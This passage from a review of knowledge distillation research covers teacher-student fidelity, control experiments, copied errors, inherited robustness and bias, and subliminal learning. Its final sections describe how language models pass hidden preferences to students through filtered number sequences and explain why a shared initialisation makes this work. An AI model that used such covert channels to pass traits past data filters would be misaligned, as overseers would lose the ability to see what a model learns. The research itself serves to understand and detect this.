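so λ = 0 is an ordinary random start and λ = 1 is a perfect copy. For λ up to 0.25, the student ended with a poor distillation loss and disagreed with the teacher on many inputs. At λ = 0.375, the final loss suddenly fell to its optimal value and agreement rose to nearly 100%. Larger values gave the same result. Plots of the loss suggest that students starting too far away settle in a different basin, a region of weights from which training leads down to its own low point. Students starting closer reach the teacher's basin.

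The jump shows that the training algorithm can find an exact copy, on the same inputs and with the same loss, if the student starts close enough to the teacher. But a student mixed from 37.5% of the teacher's weights also begins with partly trained hidden units in the teacher's order, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of starting close from the benefit of the particular features in the mixture.

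Stanton and colleagues also started students from the teacher's initial weights. Averaged over ten runs, these students agreed with the teacher on 77.10% of test images, against 77.17% for students with unrelated random starts. The KL divergence was almost the same too, at 0.838 and 0.836. The shared start did make the students' internal activity slightly more similar to the teacher's. A later section covers transfer on inputs unrelated to the task, such as noise images, where a shared start matters much more.

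In these results, the student needs many inputs to identify the teacher's function, including ones that the teacher has not trained on. But the more inputs it has to match, the less closely the training algorithm matches them all. The combined augmentations gave the lowest agreement on the training inputs, yet higher agreement on test images than some augmentations that were easier to fit. Beyer's experiments are consistent with this. A fixed teacher gave the lowest training loss but poor accuracy on new images, while mixup made the task harder and became worthwhile only with longer training. Doubling the schedule from 4,800 epochs still added 0.1 points on ImageNet.

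Getting stuck in a different basin may matter less than the plots suggest. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) compared networks that started from the same weights but were trained either independently or by distillation. The independently trained networks and the distilled ones ended in different basins. Students of the same teacher ended closer together than students of different teachers, so a teacher influences where its students end up.

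In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) started from ensembles whose members lay in different basins. On CIFAR-100, one such ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks reached 78.2% accuracy, while their best single-basin ensemble built without distillation reached 75.9%. They closed much of this gap by distilling the members of the original ensemble into networks that shared one basin. A student can thus acquire useful behaviour from a teacher in another basin without moving there. But the paper reports mainly accuracy, loss and diversity, not how often each student agreed with its own teacher.

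### Small networks with a known solution

Theory and simulation help separate the two requirements, because researchers can ensure that a small enough network meets one of them. For a linear classifier, fitting is easy and only identification matters. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear student whose weights start at zero recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it trains on at least as many inputs as there are input dimensions. With fewer inputs, it learns only the part of the teacher's weights that those inputs determine. If the teacher's weights are 2, −1 and 5, and the transfer inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the student learns 2, −1 and 0.

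Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) seem to conclude in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* that distillation makes training easier, the opposite of what Stanton and colleagues concluded. In one of the paper's models, the teacher uses all the input variables and the student uses only some. A student trained on the teacher's predictions reaches the same solution as one trained on true labels, but its training is less noisy. If an input has a 70% chance of the label 1, the label is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, while the teacher always predicts 0.7.

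The two findings are compatible because Xie and colleagues compare distillation with training on labels, while Stanton and colleagues compare the student with a perfect copy of the teacher. A student can reach a useful accuracy faster than it would with labels without matching the teacher's function. The models Xie and colleagues study also have no bad solutions in which training gets stuck.

Networks with a hidden layer do have such solutions. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The student minimises its average error over all inputs from a normal distribution, so the loss covers every input and identification cannot fail. The researchers simulated training from 10,000 random starts, using a teacher with 17 hidden units.

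| Hidden units in the student | Runs that ended in an exact match |
|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% |
| 18 | 59.3% |
| 19 | 99.6% |

In the failed runs, some of the student's units pointed away from the teacher units they should have matched. The other units had adjusted to compensate, so no small change in the weights could reduce the loss. Adding units to the student lets training escape most of these local minima. Success rates also depend on the training procedure. In a separate comparison of training algorithms, plain gradient descent succeeded in only 77.5% of runs with 19 units.

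Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, found that some teachers are much harder to copy than others of the same size. They trained students on teachers with 2 to 16 hidden units. Teachers were easiest to copy when their units responded to very different directions in the input, and hardest when the units pointed in nearly the same direction. Students succeeded less often when the teacher had more units and more often when the input had more dimensions.

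Many failures happened when a student unit drifted so far that all the training inputs fell on one side of its kink, the point where a ReLU switches on. Such a unit is either always off or purely linear on those inputs, so it can no longer match the teacher's kink. Students whose initial weights were more similar to the teacher's succeeded more often, which agrees with Stanton's mixing experiment. Adam did not improve the success rate here either, but combining a faster learning rate for the output layer with a slower one for the hidden layer's biases did.

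Both 2026 studies support Stanton's finding that training can miss an exact solution even when the student has enough capacity. They also suggest adding hidden units to the student, since one or two extra prevented most failures in Huang's networks. Stanton's larger students gained little, but they had more layers, whereas Huang's had more units in the same layer. The small networks also have at most a few dozen hidden units and learn from random numbers instead of photographs. They show that fitting can fail even without a shortage of data, but not how much of a ResNet's disagreement with its teacher comes from such failures.

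## Experiments that replace the teacher's signal with a control

The students in Stanton's and Beyer's experiments often gained accuracy from distillation without agreeing closely with their teachers. The gain may come from something the teacher learned, or soft targets may help even when they contain no knowledge. Researchers can separate these explanations by training another student the same way but replacing the teacher's output with a control, such as a uniform distribution that gives every class the same probability. Any gain that the control also produces does not depend on the teacher.

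### Why soft labels might help

Hinton and colleagues attributed the gain to "dark knowledge", the information about similarities between classes in a teacher's small probabilities. Much of this information seems to be the same across teachers of different sizes. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger network on a dataset of bird photographs in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024). For 78% of the training images, the two networks shared at least two of their top three classes. The larger teachers in their experiments spread probability more evenly over the wrong classes, and the researchers suggest this is one reason a more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student. If good networks mostly agree about class similarities, a student can learn them without resembling its own teacher in particular.

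Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed a different explanation in 2020. As Lanzillotta and colleagues summarise it, networks with different initialisations learn complementary features, and distillation gives the student features it would not have found alone. For example, one network might recognise cars by their wheels and another by their windows.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain the gain by noise in the labels. Some inputs are ambiguous, so the label in the dataset is one draw from several possible ones. Let p*(x) be the true probabilities of the classes for input x, and let ℓ_y(x) be the loss of some fixed student when the label is y. Ordinary training uses ℓ_y(x) for the one label that was drawn. A perfect teacher would supply p*(x), and training would use the average Σ_y p*_y(x) ℓ_y(x). The two have the same expected value,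 but the law of total variance gives

Var( ℓ_y(x) ) = Var( Σ_y p*_y(x) ℓ_y(x) ) + average over x of Var( ℓ_y(x) given x )

The last term cannot be negative, so the perfect teacher's loss never has higher variance than the loss on drawn labels. The two variances are equal only if the student's loss is the same for every label that x could have. Averaging over N independent examples divides both variances by N.

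Suppose a badly written digit is a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 9 with probability 0.2, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Its loss is 0.51 if the label is 4 and 0.92 if it is 9. If the target is the true probabilities instead of a label, the loss is always 0.59.

This argument applies only to a student fixed in advance, but training chooses the student based on its loss. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) argues that lower variance does not by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Menon and colleagues partly address this gap with a bound on the student's expected loss, in which the penalty for a finite sample shrinks as the variance falls.

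Real teachers only approximate p*. Menon and colleagues show that the expected squared gap between the distillation loss and the student's true expected loss is at most

(1/N) Var( Σ_y p_y(x) ℓ_y(x) ) + C · (average distance between p(x) and p*(x))²

where p(x) is the teacher's output and C is a constant. The variance term shrinks as N grows, but the teacher's error does not. Distillation should therefore help most when the student has few examples, and the best teacher should be the one with the best probabilities, which need not be the most accurate.

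In one test on CIFAR-100, teachers with 8 to 56 layers became steadily more accurate with depth, but their probabilities on test images got worse beyond 14 layers. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate 8-layer student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) also found that teachers with better estimates of the true probabilities produced more accurate students, whose accuracy fluctuated less near the end of training.

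Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argue that much of the benefit is regularisation. At temperature 1, Hinton's loss trains the student on a single mixed target:

α y + (1 − α) p

where y is the true label and p the teacher's output. Replacing p with the uniform distribution gives label smoothing, a standard way of discouraging overconfidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution.

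"Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization" found that deliberately poor teachers can still improve a student. On CIFAR-100, the small network MobileNetV2 reached 68.4% accuracy when trained on labels and 71.1% when taught by a fully trained ResNet-18 with 75.9% accuracy. The same teacher stopped after one epoch, when it was right on only 15.5% of images, still raised the student to 70.7%. Using MobileNetV2 as the teacher also improved ResNet-18, from 75.9% to 77.3%. But random guessing on CIFAR-100 gives 1%, so even the teacher trained for one epoch had learned something about the classes. A hand-made target, with a high probability for the correct class and equal ones for the rest, performed about as well as a normal teacher, which is more direct evidence that the student can improve without learning from the teacher which classes are similar.

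Two findings count against treating distillation as label smoothing. Label smoothing always pushes a network toward lower confidence, but Sultan's *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) found that a distilled student's confidence depends on the choice of teacher. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), an MNIST teacher trained with label smoothing had a test error of 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%. Hinton's student, which learned from a slightly less accurate teacher, had an error of 0.74%. If only the teacher's accuracy and the softness of its outputs mattered, the smoothed teacher should have produced the better student.

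The regularisation and variance-reduction explanations overlap. Menon and colleagues point out in *Why distillation helps* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, that label smoothing also reduces variance but adds some bias. With α = 0.9, it multiplies the variance due to random labels by 0.81. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) interprets the teacher's output as prior knowledge in a Bayesian model, which makes a uniform target a prior with no information about the input. A uniform control can therefore show whether information about particular inputs matters, but it cannot separate regularisation from variance reduction.

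### A uniform target in place of the teacher

The largest test of this kind is *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, by Israel Mason-Williams, Gabryel Mason-Williams and Helen Yannakoudakis, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained 4,189 models on images, sounds and text. Most of the experiments were self-distillation in which the student started from the teacher's initial weights, so it could in principle have become an exact copy.

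They compared the distilled students with two controls:

- A same-start control has the teacher's initial weights and trains only on true labels, in a different order.
- A uniform-target control trains exactly like a distilled student, but its target gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

The teacher's output, or the uniform target, made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the training signal. This share, here called the teacher weight, is 1 − α in Hinton's loss. The main experiments used a temperature of 1.

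Mason-Williams and colleagues counted a result as transfer only if, on most of four measures, the distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were. One measure compares the networks' top answers, one compares their rankings of the classes, and two compare their probabilities. This definition excludes agreement that arises because both networks are good at the task or share a starting point.

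Each row of the table gives results for one teacher, averaged over ten students. Each figure for distillation and for the uniform target is the best result from the three weights.

| Data and network | Accuracy, same start | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uniform target | Disagreement with teacher, closest control | Disagreement with teacher, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
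| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet with strong augmentation, ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words), VGGish | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| UrbanSound8K (city noises), VGGish | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| TinyShakespeare (text), Nano-GPT | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

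The uniform target produced the most accurate students in the first five rows. It needed a suitable weight, since a weight of 0.9 cut accuracy on augmented TinyImageNet to 40.0%. Distillation was better on ImageNet and TinyShakespeare. On TinyShakespeare, the networks predict the next character, which is often uncertain, so a gain there would follow from Menon's variance argument. On ImageNet, the student was smaller than the teacher, but this can't fully explain the gain, because in a similar test on TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-50 reached 50.4%, against 51.2% with the uniform target.

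Transfer was often marginal, particularly when the teacher had fitted its training data almost perfectly. Without strong augmentation, the TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its probabilities on those images were close to the true labels and distillation differed little from ordinary training. With strong augmentation, the teacher classified only 84% of its training images correctly, and distillation cut disagreement with the teacher by about six percentage points, but the uniform target still produced more accurate students. A student can therefore copy a good deal from its teacher even when the copying does not explain its gain in accuracy.

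### Copying the teacher's errors

Mason-Williams and colleagues also separated the inputs that the teacher classified correctly from those it got wrong, and calculated for each group how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the closest control did. When transfer was more than marginal, this difference was usually larger on the teacher's errors. For Nano-GPT it was as much as 10 percentage points on errors but only slightly more than 2 on correct answers. For TinyImageNet it was about 12 points on errors with augmentation, compared with 0.2 without.

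Agreement has more room to rise on the teacher's errors, so these figures do not show that students learn errors more readily than correct answers. Suppose a control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the inputs that the teacher gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. A student that closes a fifth of the gap to full agreement in each group gains 2 percentage points on the correct answers and 10 on the errors. The practical concern remains, because most of the additional agreement in such a case is copied mistakes.

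The asymmetry grew with the student's size. When the researchers widened TinyShakespeare students from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, the extra agreement became about 2.4 times as large on correct answers and more than five times as large on errors.

A teacher's error on a training input passes to a student that matches the mixed target if that target gives the wrong class the highest probability. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class 0.7 and the true class 0.3. With a teacher weight of 0.9, the target gives the wrong class 0.63 and the true class 0.37, so the student repeats the error. With a weight of 0.5, the wrong class gets 0.35 and the true class 0.65. If the weight is 0.5 or less, the true class always gets at least half of the probability, although the student's confidence still falls.

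To test directly whether students copy a teacher's errors, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a Nano-GPT teacher on a copy of TinyShakespeare in which "tha" replaced every "the", then distilled that teacher into students. They gave each model ordinary prompts containing "th" and counted its completions of the word.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Same-start control | 106 | 665 |
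| Distilled, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Uniform target, weight 0.9 | 127 | 826 |

The student with a teacher weight of 0.9 copied the planted error almost completely, while the student with a weight of 0.1 behaved like the control. The uniform target did not produce the error, so the teacher's signal must have caused it. The sharp rise in copying between weights of 0.5 and 0.9 fits the arithmetic of the mixed target. But "the" is very common in the text, so the students saw many examples of the error. The experiment does not show that students copy a teacher's rare mistakes as easily.

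### Students with less data than their teachers

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a teacher on a full dataset, then trained pairs of students with the same architecture on subsets of different sizes. One student in each pair learned from the true labels and the other from the teacher's outputs. They also trained students with label smoothing. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100.

| Share of the training data | Accuracy with true labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
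|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 points | +9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing added about half a point of accuracy whatever the amount of data, while distillation added 25.5 points when the student had 5,000 images. Distillation's gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it added 6.0 points with 10% of the data, while label smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.8. These results support Lanzillotta and colleagues' view that distillation is not merely label smoothing. The teacher had learned from all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, so its outputs, unlike label smoothing, could pass on information from the 45,000 images that the student never saw.

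The teacher's soft probabilities contributed to the gains, which shrank when students received only its top answer, particularly with little data, and grew with higher temperatures. As Menon's bound predicts, the advantage disappeared as data became plentiful. On an extended version of CIFAR-10 with up to 20 times the teacher's data, training on true labels outperformed distillation once the student had more data than its teacher.

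A poor teacher could still help. In another test, Lanzillotta and colleagues took networks pretrained on a large image collection, retrained only their last layers on a new dataset, and used them as teachers. On photographs of cars, a teacher with 55.0% accuracy produced students with 73.8%, against 70.2% for students trained on labels. The teacher's students were much more accurate than the teacher, so they cannot have been close copies of it. On Food101, which has about 76,000 training images, students trained on labels did better, with 81.8% against 75.1% for the teacher's students.

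In the self-distillation tests, fidelity and gains in accuracy nevertheless rose together, as the section on image classifiers described. As students received more data from the extended CIFAR-10, their agreement with the teacher on training and test images converged, but to a value below 100%, even when the teacher was smaller than the student. The researchers caution that they did not optimise the training settings for this dataset.

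Higher temperatures made the CIFAR-10 students more accurate on new images but reduced their agreement with the teacher on the training images. Distillation made the internal activity of student image classifiers more similar to the teacher's, especially with little data. In language models, it often produced less similarity than training on labels did, so the mechanism may differ between images and text.

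### How far the two studies conflict

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation acts mainly as a data-dependent regulariser, while Lanzillotta and colleagues find evidence for dark knowledge. Much of the disagreement comes from different experimental conditions.

| Condition | Mason-Williams and colleagues | Lanzillotta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the teacher's data | All | 2% to 100%, and more on CIFAR-10 |
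| Temperature | 1, with some tests at 2 and 4 | Tuned for each dataset, from 0.1 to 100 |
| Student's starting weights | Same as the teacher's, in self-distillation | Usually unrelated to the teacher's |
| Control | Uniform target at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Smoothed labels at a single weight of 0.1 |

The share of the teacher's training data given to the student accounts for the largest difference. A student trained on all of it can gain little from the teacher beyond better probabilities, and a regulariser may work just as well. The teacher has much more to add when the student is trained on only a tenth of the data, because it has also learned from the rest. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test that case, so their results do not contradict the 25-point gain.

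The two studies still differ when all the data is used. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation beat label smoothing by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, while the uniform target did better on TinyImageNet. Temperature may be the reason. A teacher that fits its training images almost perfectly gives nearly hard labels at temperature 1, and a higher temperature makes the differences among its wrong classes visible again. Mason-Williams and colleagues did find that higher temperatures reduced both accuracy and transfer. On TinyShakespeare, the largest increase in agreement with the teacher fell from 6.3 points at temperature 1 to 2.2 at temperature 4 on the teacher's errors, and from 1.9 to 0.1 on its correct answers. But they tested higher temperatures only on ImageNet and TinyShakespeare, not on SVHN or unaugmented TinyImageNet, where softening should matter most. The TinyShakespeare teacher's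 outputs were also already soft, since it was right on only about 72% of its training characters.

The controls were also tuned to different degrees. Lanzillotta and colleagues copied the label-smoothing settings of Yuan and colleagues, while Mason-Williams and colleagues tried three weights for the uniform target and found that the best weight varied. A better-tuned control might have narrowed the 1.6-point gap on the full CIFAR-100, but it could hardly have closed the 25-point gap with a tenth of the data, because a uniform target contains no information about the missing images.

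The evidence therefore supports both explanations under different conditions. If a student has the same data as its teacher, an accuracy gain of one or two points is weak evidence that it has learned anything specific from the teacher, but if it has much less data, most of the gain must come from the teacher. Xie and colleagues add that earlier theories mostly describe the student that minimises the distillation loss, not how training approaches that minimum. Real students often stop short of it, so none of these theories fully describes them.

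### What students inherit besides accuracy

A student can also acquire properties of its teacher that the loss does not explicitly target. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared distilled image classifiers with students trained without a teacher. They distilled students by matching the teacher's probabilities, by matching an intermediate layer, or by a contrastive method that trains the student's representation of each image to resemble the teacher's.

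Their clearest result is that a student can inherit its teacher's tolerance to colour changes. They trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with randomly altered colours, and its top answer stayed the same for 92.5% of test images when the researchers changed the colours. They trained two ResNet-18 students without altered colours. The one trained alone gave the same answer for 71.3% of images, and the one trained to match the teacher's probabilities did so for 82.1%, which closed about half the gap to the teacher. When the researchers used a teacher that had not trained on altered colours, the students' consistency dropped considerably. This control keeps the distillation method and removes only the teacher's colour tolerance, so it shows that the students' gain came from that tolerance. Matching an intermediate layer did not transfer the tolerance, and the researchers suggest that the layer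 they chose was too early in the network.

Weaknesses transferred too, though less strongly. Ojha and colleagues made adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the teacher. Images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher also fooled a ResNet-18 trained alone 44.2% of the time, and a ResNet-18 distilled from that teacher 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar test with VGG networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. Distillation had therefore passed on some of the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than making the students more fragile in general.

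Distilled students also came to rely on similar parts of an image to their teacher. For each of 5,000 test images, the researchers mapped the regions that most influenced each network's score for the correct class. With all three methods, the distilled students' maps resembled the teacher's more often than the maps of students trained alone did.

Distillation increased agreement between teacher and student most on unusual inputs. On images reduced to their edges, a student trained alone agreed with the teacher 12% of the time, and some distillation methods raised this to 30% or more. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, distillation barely changed agreement, as Stanton and colleagues had found on CIFAR-100. But students trained alone already agreed with their teachers on at least 75% of these photographs, so there was less room for improvement.

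A teacher can also pass on uneven performance. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify faces by gender, using data that made it less accurate for one racial group. A student trained without the teacher on more balanced data performed about equally well for every group. Distillation on the same data raised the student's accuracy overall, but by less for the group on which the teacher was weak.

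A difference in architecture limits what a student inherits from its teacher. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network, adversarial images that fooled the teacher fooled distilled and independently trained students about equally often. Distillation also transferred only a little of a transformer's tolerance to colour changes. The experiments mostly used ImageNet and MNIST, and the students also trained on true labels, so the results do not establish how much would transfer in other tasks.

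More recent work has mostly looked for what students lose. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a 2026 position paper by Wenshuo Wang, collects evidence that students can keep a teacher's main score while losing other properties. Students do not automatically inherit calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They can also lose robustness to unusual inputs and equal performance across groups of people. For distilled models of computer code, the MetaCompress method detected differences in behaviour in up to 62% of cases that accuracy tests had missed. Under adversarial attack, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'.

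Students can also inherit information that a developer meant to exclude. Some developers distil a model partly to protect its private training data, since the student never trains on that data directly. Wang cites evidence that distillation alone gives limited protection against membership inference, an attack that determines whether a given example was in the training data. The amount of information leaked varies with the distillation objective.

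## Transfer through unrelated inputs, and the role of a shared starting point

A student can also acquire a skill or preference from its teacher by matching the teacher's outputs on seemingly unrelated inputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, as later papers describe it, the researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to tell a language model that it loves owls. They ask this teacher to continue lists of numbers, discard every answer that contains anything else, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction, but it comes to name owls as its favourite animal.

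In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a preference for cats, using a 7-billion-parameter version of the open language model Qwen. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, compared with 91.1% for a student of the teacher with this preference. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference named cats in 2.9% of its answers, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

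According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explained this by a shared starting point, meaning the teacher and student had the same weights before the teacher acquired its preference.

### Why a shared start moves the student toward the teacher

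Let θ₀ be the weights that both networks start from, and let Δ be the change that the teacher's training made to them. Let J be the table of slopes that gives how each output on some input x changes with each weight at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's training has moved its outputs on x by about JΔ. The student is still at θ₀, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by the same amount. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

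η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is a squared length and can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on x unchanged, to this order of approximation. Nothing in the calculation depends on what x is or what the outputs mean, so a small step toward the teacher's outputs on any input cannot move the student away from the teacher's update. If the teacher learned its task in one small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that lowers the task loss fastest, so the student's step cannot raise that loss either.

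For example, suppose a network has two weights and the teacher's training changed them by (3, −1). On one noise input, the output's slopes with respect to the weights are (1, 2), so the teacher's output moved by 3 − 2 = 1. The student's step is proportional to (1, 2), so its second weight increases even though the teacher's decreased. The student still gets closer to the teacher, because the inner product of (1, 2) and (3, −1) is 1, which is positive. On a second input with slopes (2, 1), the teacher's output moved by 5. The only weight change that matches the teacher on both inputs is (3, −1), the teacher's own update.

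The argument fails for independently trained networks. The student's outputs on x now differ from the teacher's mainly because two random networks compute different functions, so closing that gap teaches the student little about the task. The slopes also differ. If the student's slopes on the first input are (−1, 2) and the teacher's output is again higher by 1, the student's step is proportional to (−1, 2), and its inner product with (3, −1) is −5. Even a positive inner product would mean little, because weights at the same position in the two networks don't correspond to each other.

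The calculation gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size, and it covers only small changes. But training takes thousands of steps, and the teacher's weights may move a long way. According to *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), Kitkana and Arora found that the alignment stays positive throughout training in a small digit classifier. Li and colleagues found the same, but the alignment at each step was weak and noisy.

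### Digit classifiers trained only on noise

Brockers and colleagues tested which parts of the starting weights the teacher and student have to share. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, followed by two output layers. The class layer gave ten logits, one for each digit, and the auxiliary layer gave ten outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on labelled MNIST digits using only its class layer. This training never adjusted the auxiliary layer's weights, but the auxiliary outputs changed because the hidden layers beneath them did.

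The student started with the teacher's initial weights and received 60,000 images of random noise in each of five epochs. It was trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on those images, with squared error as the loss. Its training data included no digits or labels, and its class layer received no training. The researchers then used that class layer to classify real digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

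They repeated the experiment after giving some of the student's layers fresh random weights:

| Student layers with fresh random weights | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rose with the number of auxiliary outputs and approached the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer, or both | Less efficient transfer, which recovered with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary layer | Severe loss of accuracy |
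| Class layer | Chance level for every number of auxiliary outputs |

The hidden layers can therefore differ from the start, but the output layers have to be compatible. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, students reached 75.16% accuracy with the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% with different ones. The second group also started with different weights in both output layers, and a change to either layer could explain the failure, so the result doesn't show that student and teacher must share all their initial weights.

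Let z(x) be the activity of the 256 units in the last hidden layer. The auxiliary outputs are Ω_A z(x) and the class logits are Ω_C z(x), where Ω_A and Ω_C are the weights of the two output layers (leaving out biases). Suppose the two networks have the same Ω_A and it has 256 linearly independent rows. If their auxiliary outputs are equal, z(x) must be equal too. Under the linear identifiability theorem, the representations of two networks with equal outputs could still differ by an invertible matrix, but sharing the output layer removes that freedom. If the networks also share Ω_C, they predict the same digit.

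With fewer auxiliary outputs, the student matches only the part of z(x) that those outputs depend on. Ten outputs capture roughly 10/256, or 4%, of the variation. The equality also holds only on noise images, so the student's hidden layers have to generalise from noise to digits, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

A student with a random class layer has an average accuracy of exactly 10%, however good its representation is. Random initialisation makes every assignment of the ten digits to the ten outputs equally likely, so on average one digit in ten is assigned to its correct output. A single student can score higher by chance. If it separates the digits perfectly and two of them fall on the right outputs, its accuracy is about 20%.

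The teacher's class layer also has to stay close to its initial weights, because the student's class layer keeps those weights. Brockers and colleagues argue that it usually does. Early in training, the representation of each digit moves toward the weights of its class, and those weights then change mostly in length rather than direction.

### How much noise, how many outputs, and when transfer fails

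The number of auxiliary outputs and the number of noise images separately limit transfer. Brockers and colleagues found that with a single auxiliary output, the student's accuracy rose to about 83% as they added noise images, then declined. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, accuracy rose as they added auxiliary outputs but levelled off at about 29%.

In the most favourable setting, the student had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on a million noise images per epoch. The researchers kept the teacher's class layer and the student's auxiliary layer fixed. Although the student's hidden layers started from weights unrelated to the teacher's, it learned from the noise to classify digits almost as well as the teacher. Averaged over 20 runs, the student classified 96.82% of digits correctly and the teacher 96.86%.

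Transfer also worked, though less accurately, when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network with about the same number of parameters. In these tests the student and teacher shared only their output layers. The convolutional student needed smoothly varying noise, because noise that differs independently from pixel to pixel doesn't reliably activate its filters.

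Brockers and colleagues found several ways for transfer to fail:

- **Unsuitable size.** A student that was too narrow couldn't match the teacher's outputs. One that was too wide overfitted the noise images and failed to match the teacher on new ones.
- **Many classes.** On subsets of EMNIST with between 2 and 47 classes, the student's accuracy fell faster than the teacher's as the number of classes grew.
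- **Mismatched output layers.** Small random changes to the student's auxiliary layer turned its weight updates away from the teacher's, although training partly repaired the layer. Changes to the class layer were permanent, since that layer received no training.
- **A very wide last hidden layer.** Even when teacher and student started from identical weights, accuracy collapsed at very large widths, mainly because noisy updates turned the student's auxiliary layer away from its starting direction. Freezing that layer made the decline much slower.

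For the mismatched auxiliary layer, the paper shows that noise of standard deviation δ multiplies the alignment by at most 1/√(1 + 3dδ²), where d is the width of the last hidden layer. With d = 256 and δ = 0.02, about a third of the largest initial weight, the factor is 0.87. In the experiments, the first hidden layer closely followed this formula, but the second lost alignment faster.

Experiments on digits also suggest that matching representations matters. Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, gradually varied the student's initialisation and found that its accuracy closely tracked the similarity between its internal activity and the teacher's (r = 0.98). Transfer stopped as the weights drifted, regardless of the teacher's accuracy.

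Noise seems to suit this kind of transfer better than real data. Li and colleagues found that students learned more from the auxiliary outputs on noise than on real MNIST digits. They argue that real digits activate a narrow range of the network's internal directions, while noise activates nearly all of them. Their language-model students showed a similar pattern, naming cats 90.8% of the time after training on the teacher's continuations of random numbers, 63.1% with gibberish prompts and 34.3% with medical questions.

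### Language models that share pretrained weights

A language model has one output layer for its entire vocabulary. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the tokens for numbers may act like the auxiliary outputs and the tokens for animals like the class outputs, but they tested only image classifiers. Two copies of a pretrained model have identical layers, so their output layers are compatible.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer of preferences through number lists to divergence tokens, the tokens at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different things. A cat-loving teacher, for example, might continue a list with 654 where an owl-loving one would write 651. According to Brockers and colleagues, about 5% of tokens carry most of the signal. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded the divergence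 tokens from the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for the student to acquire the preference, but paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

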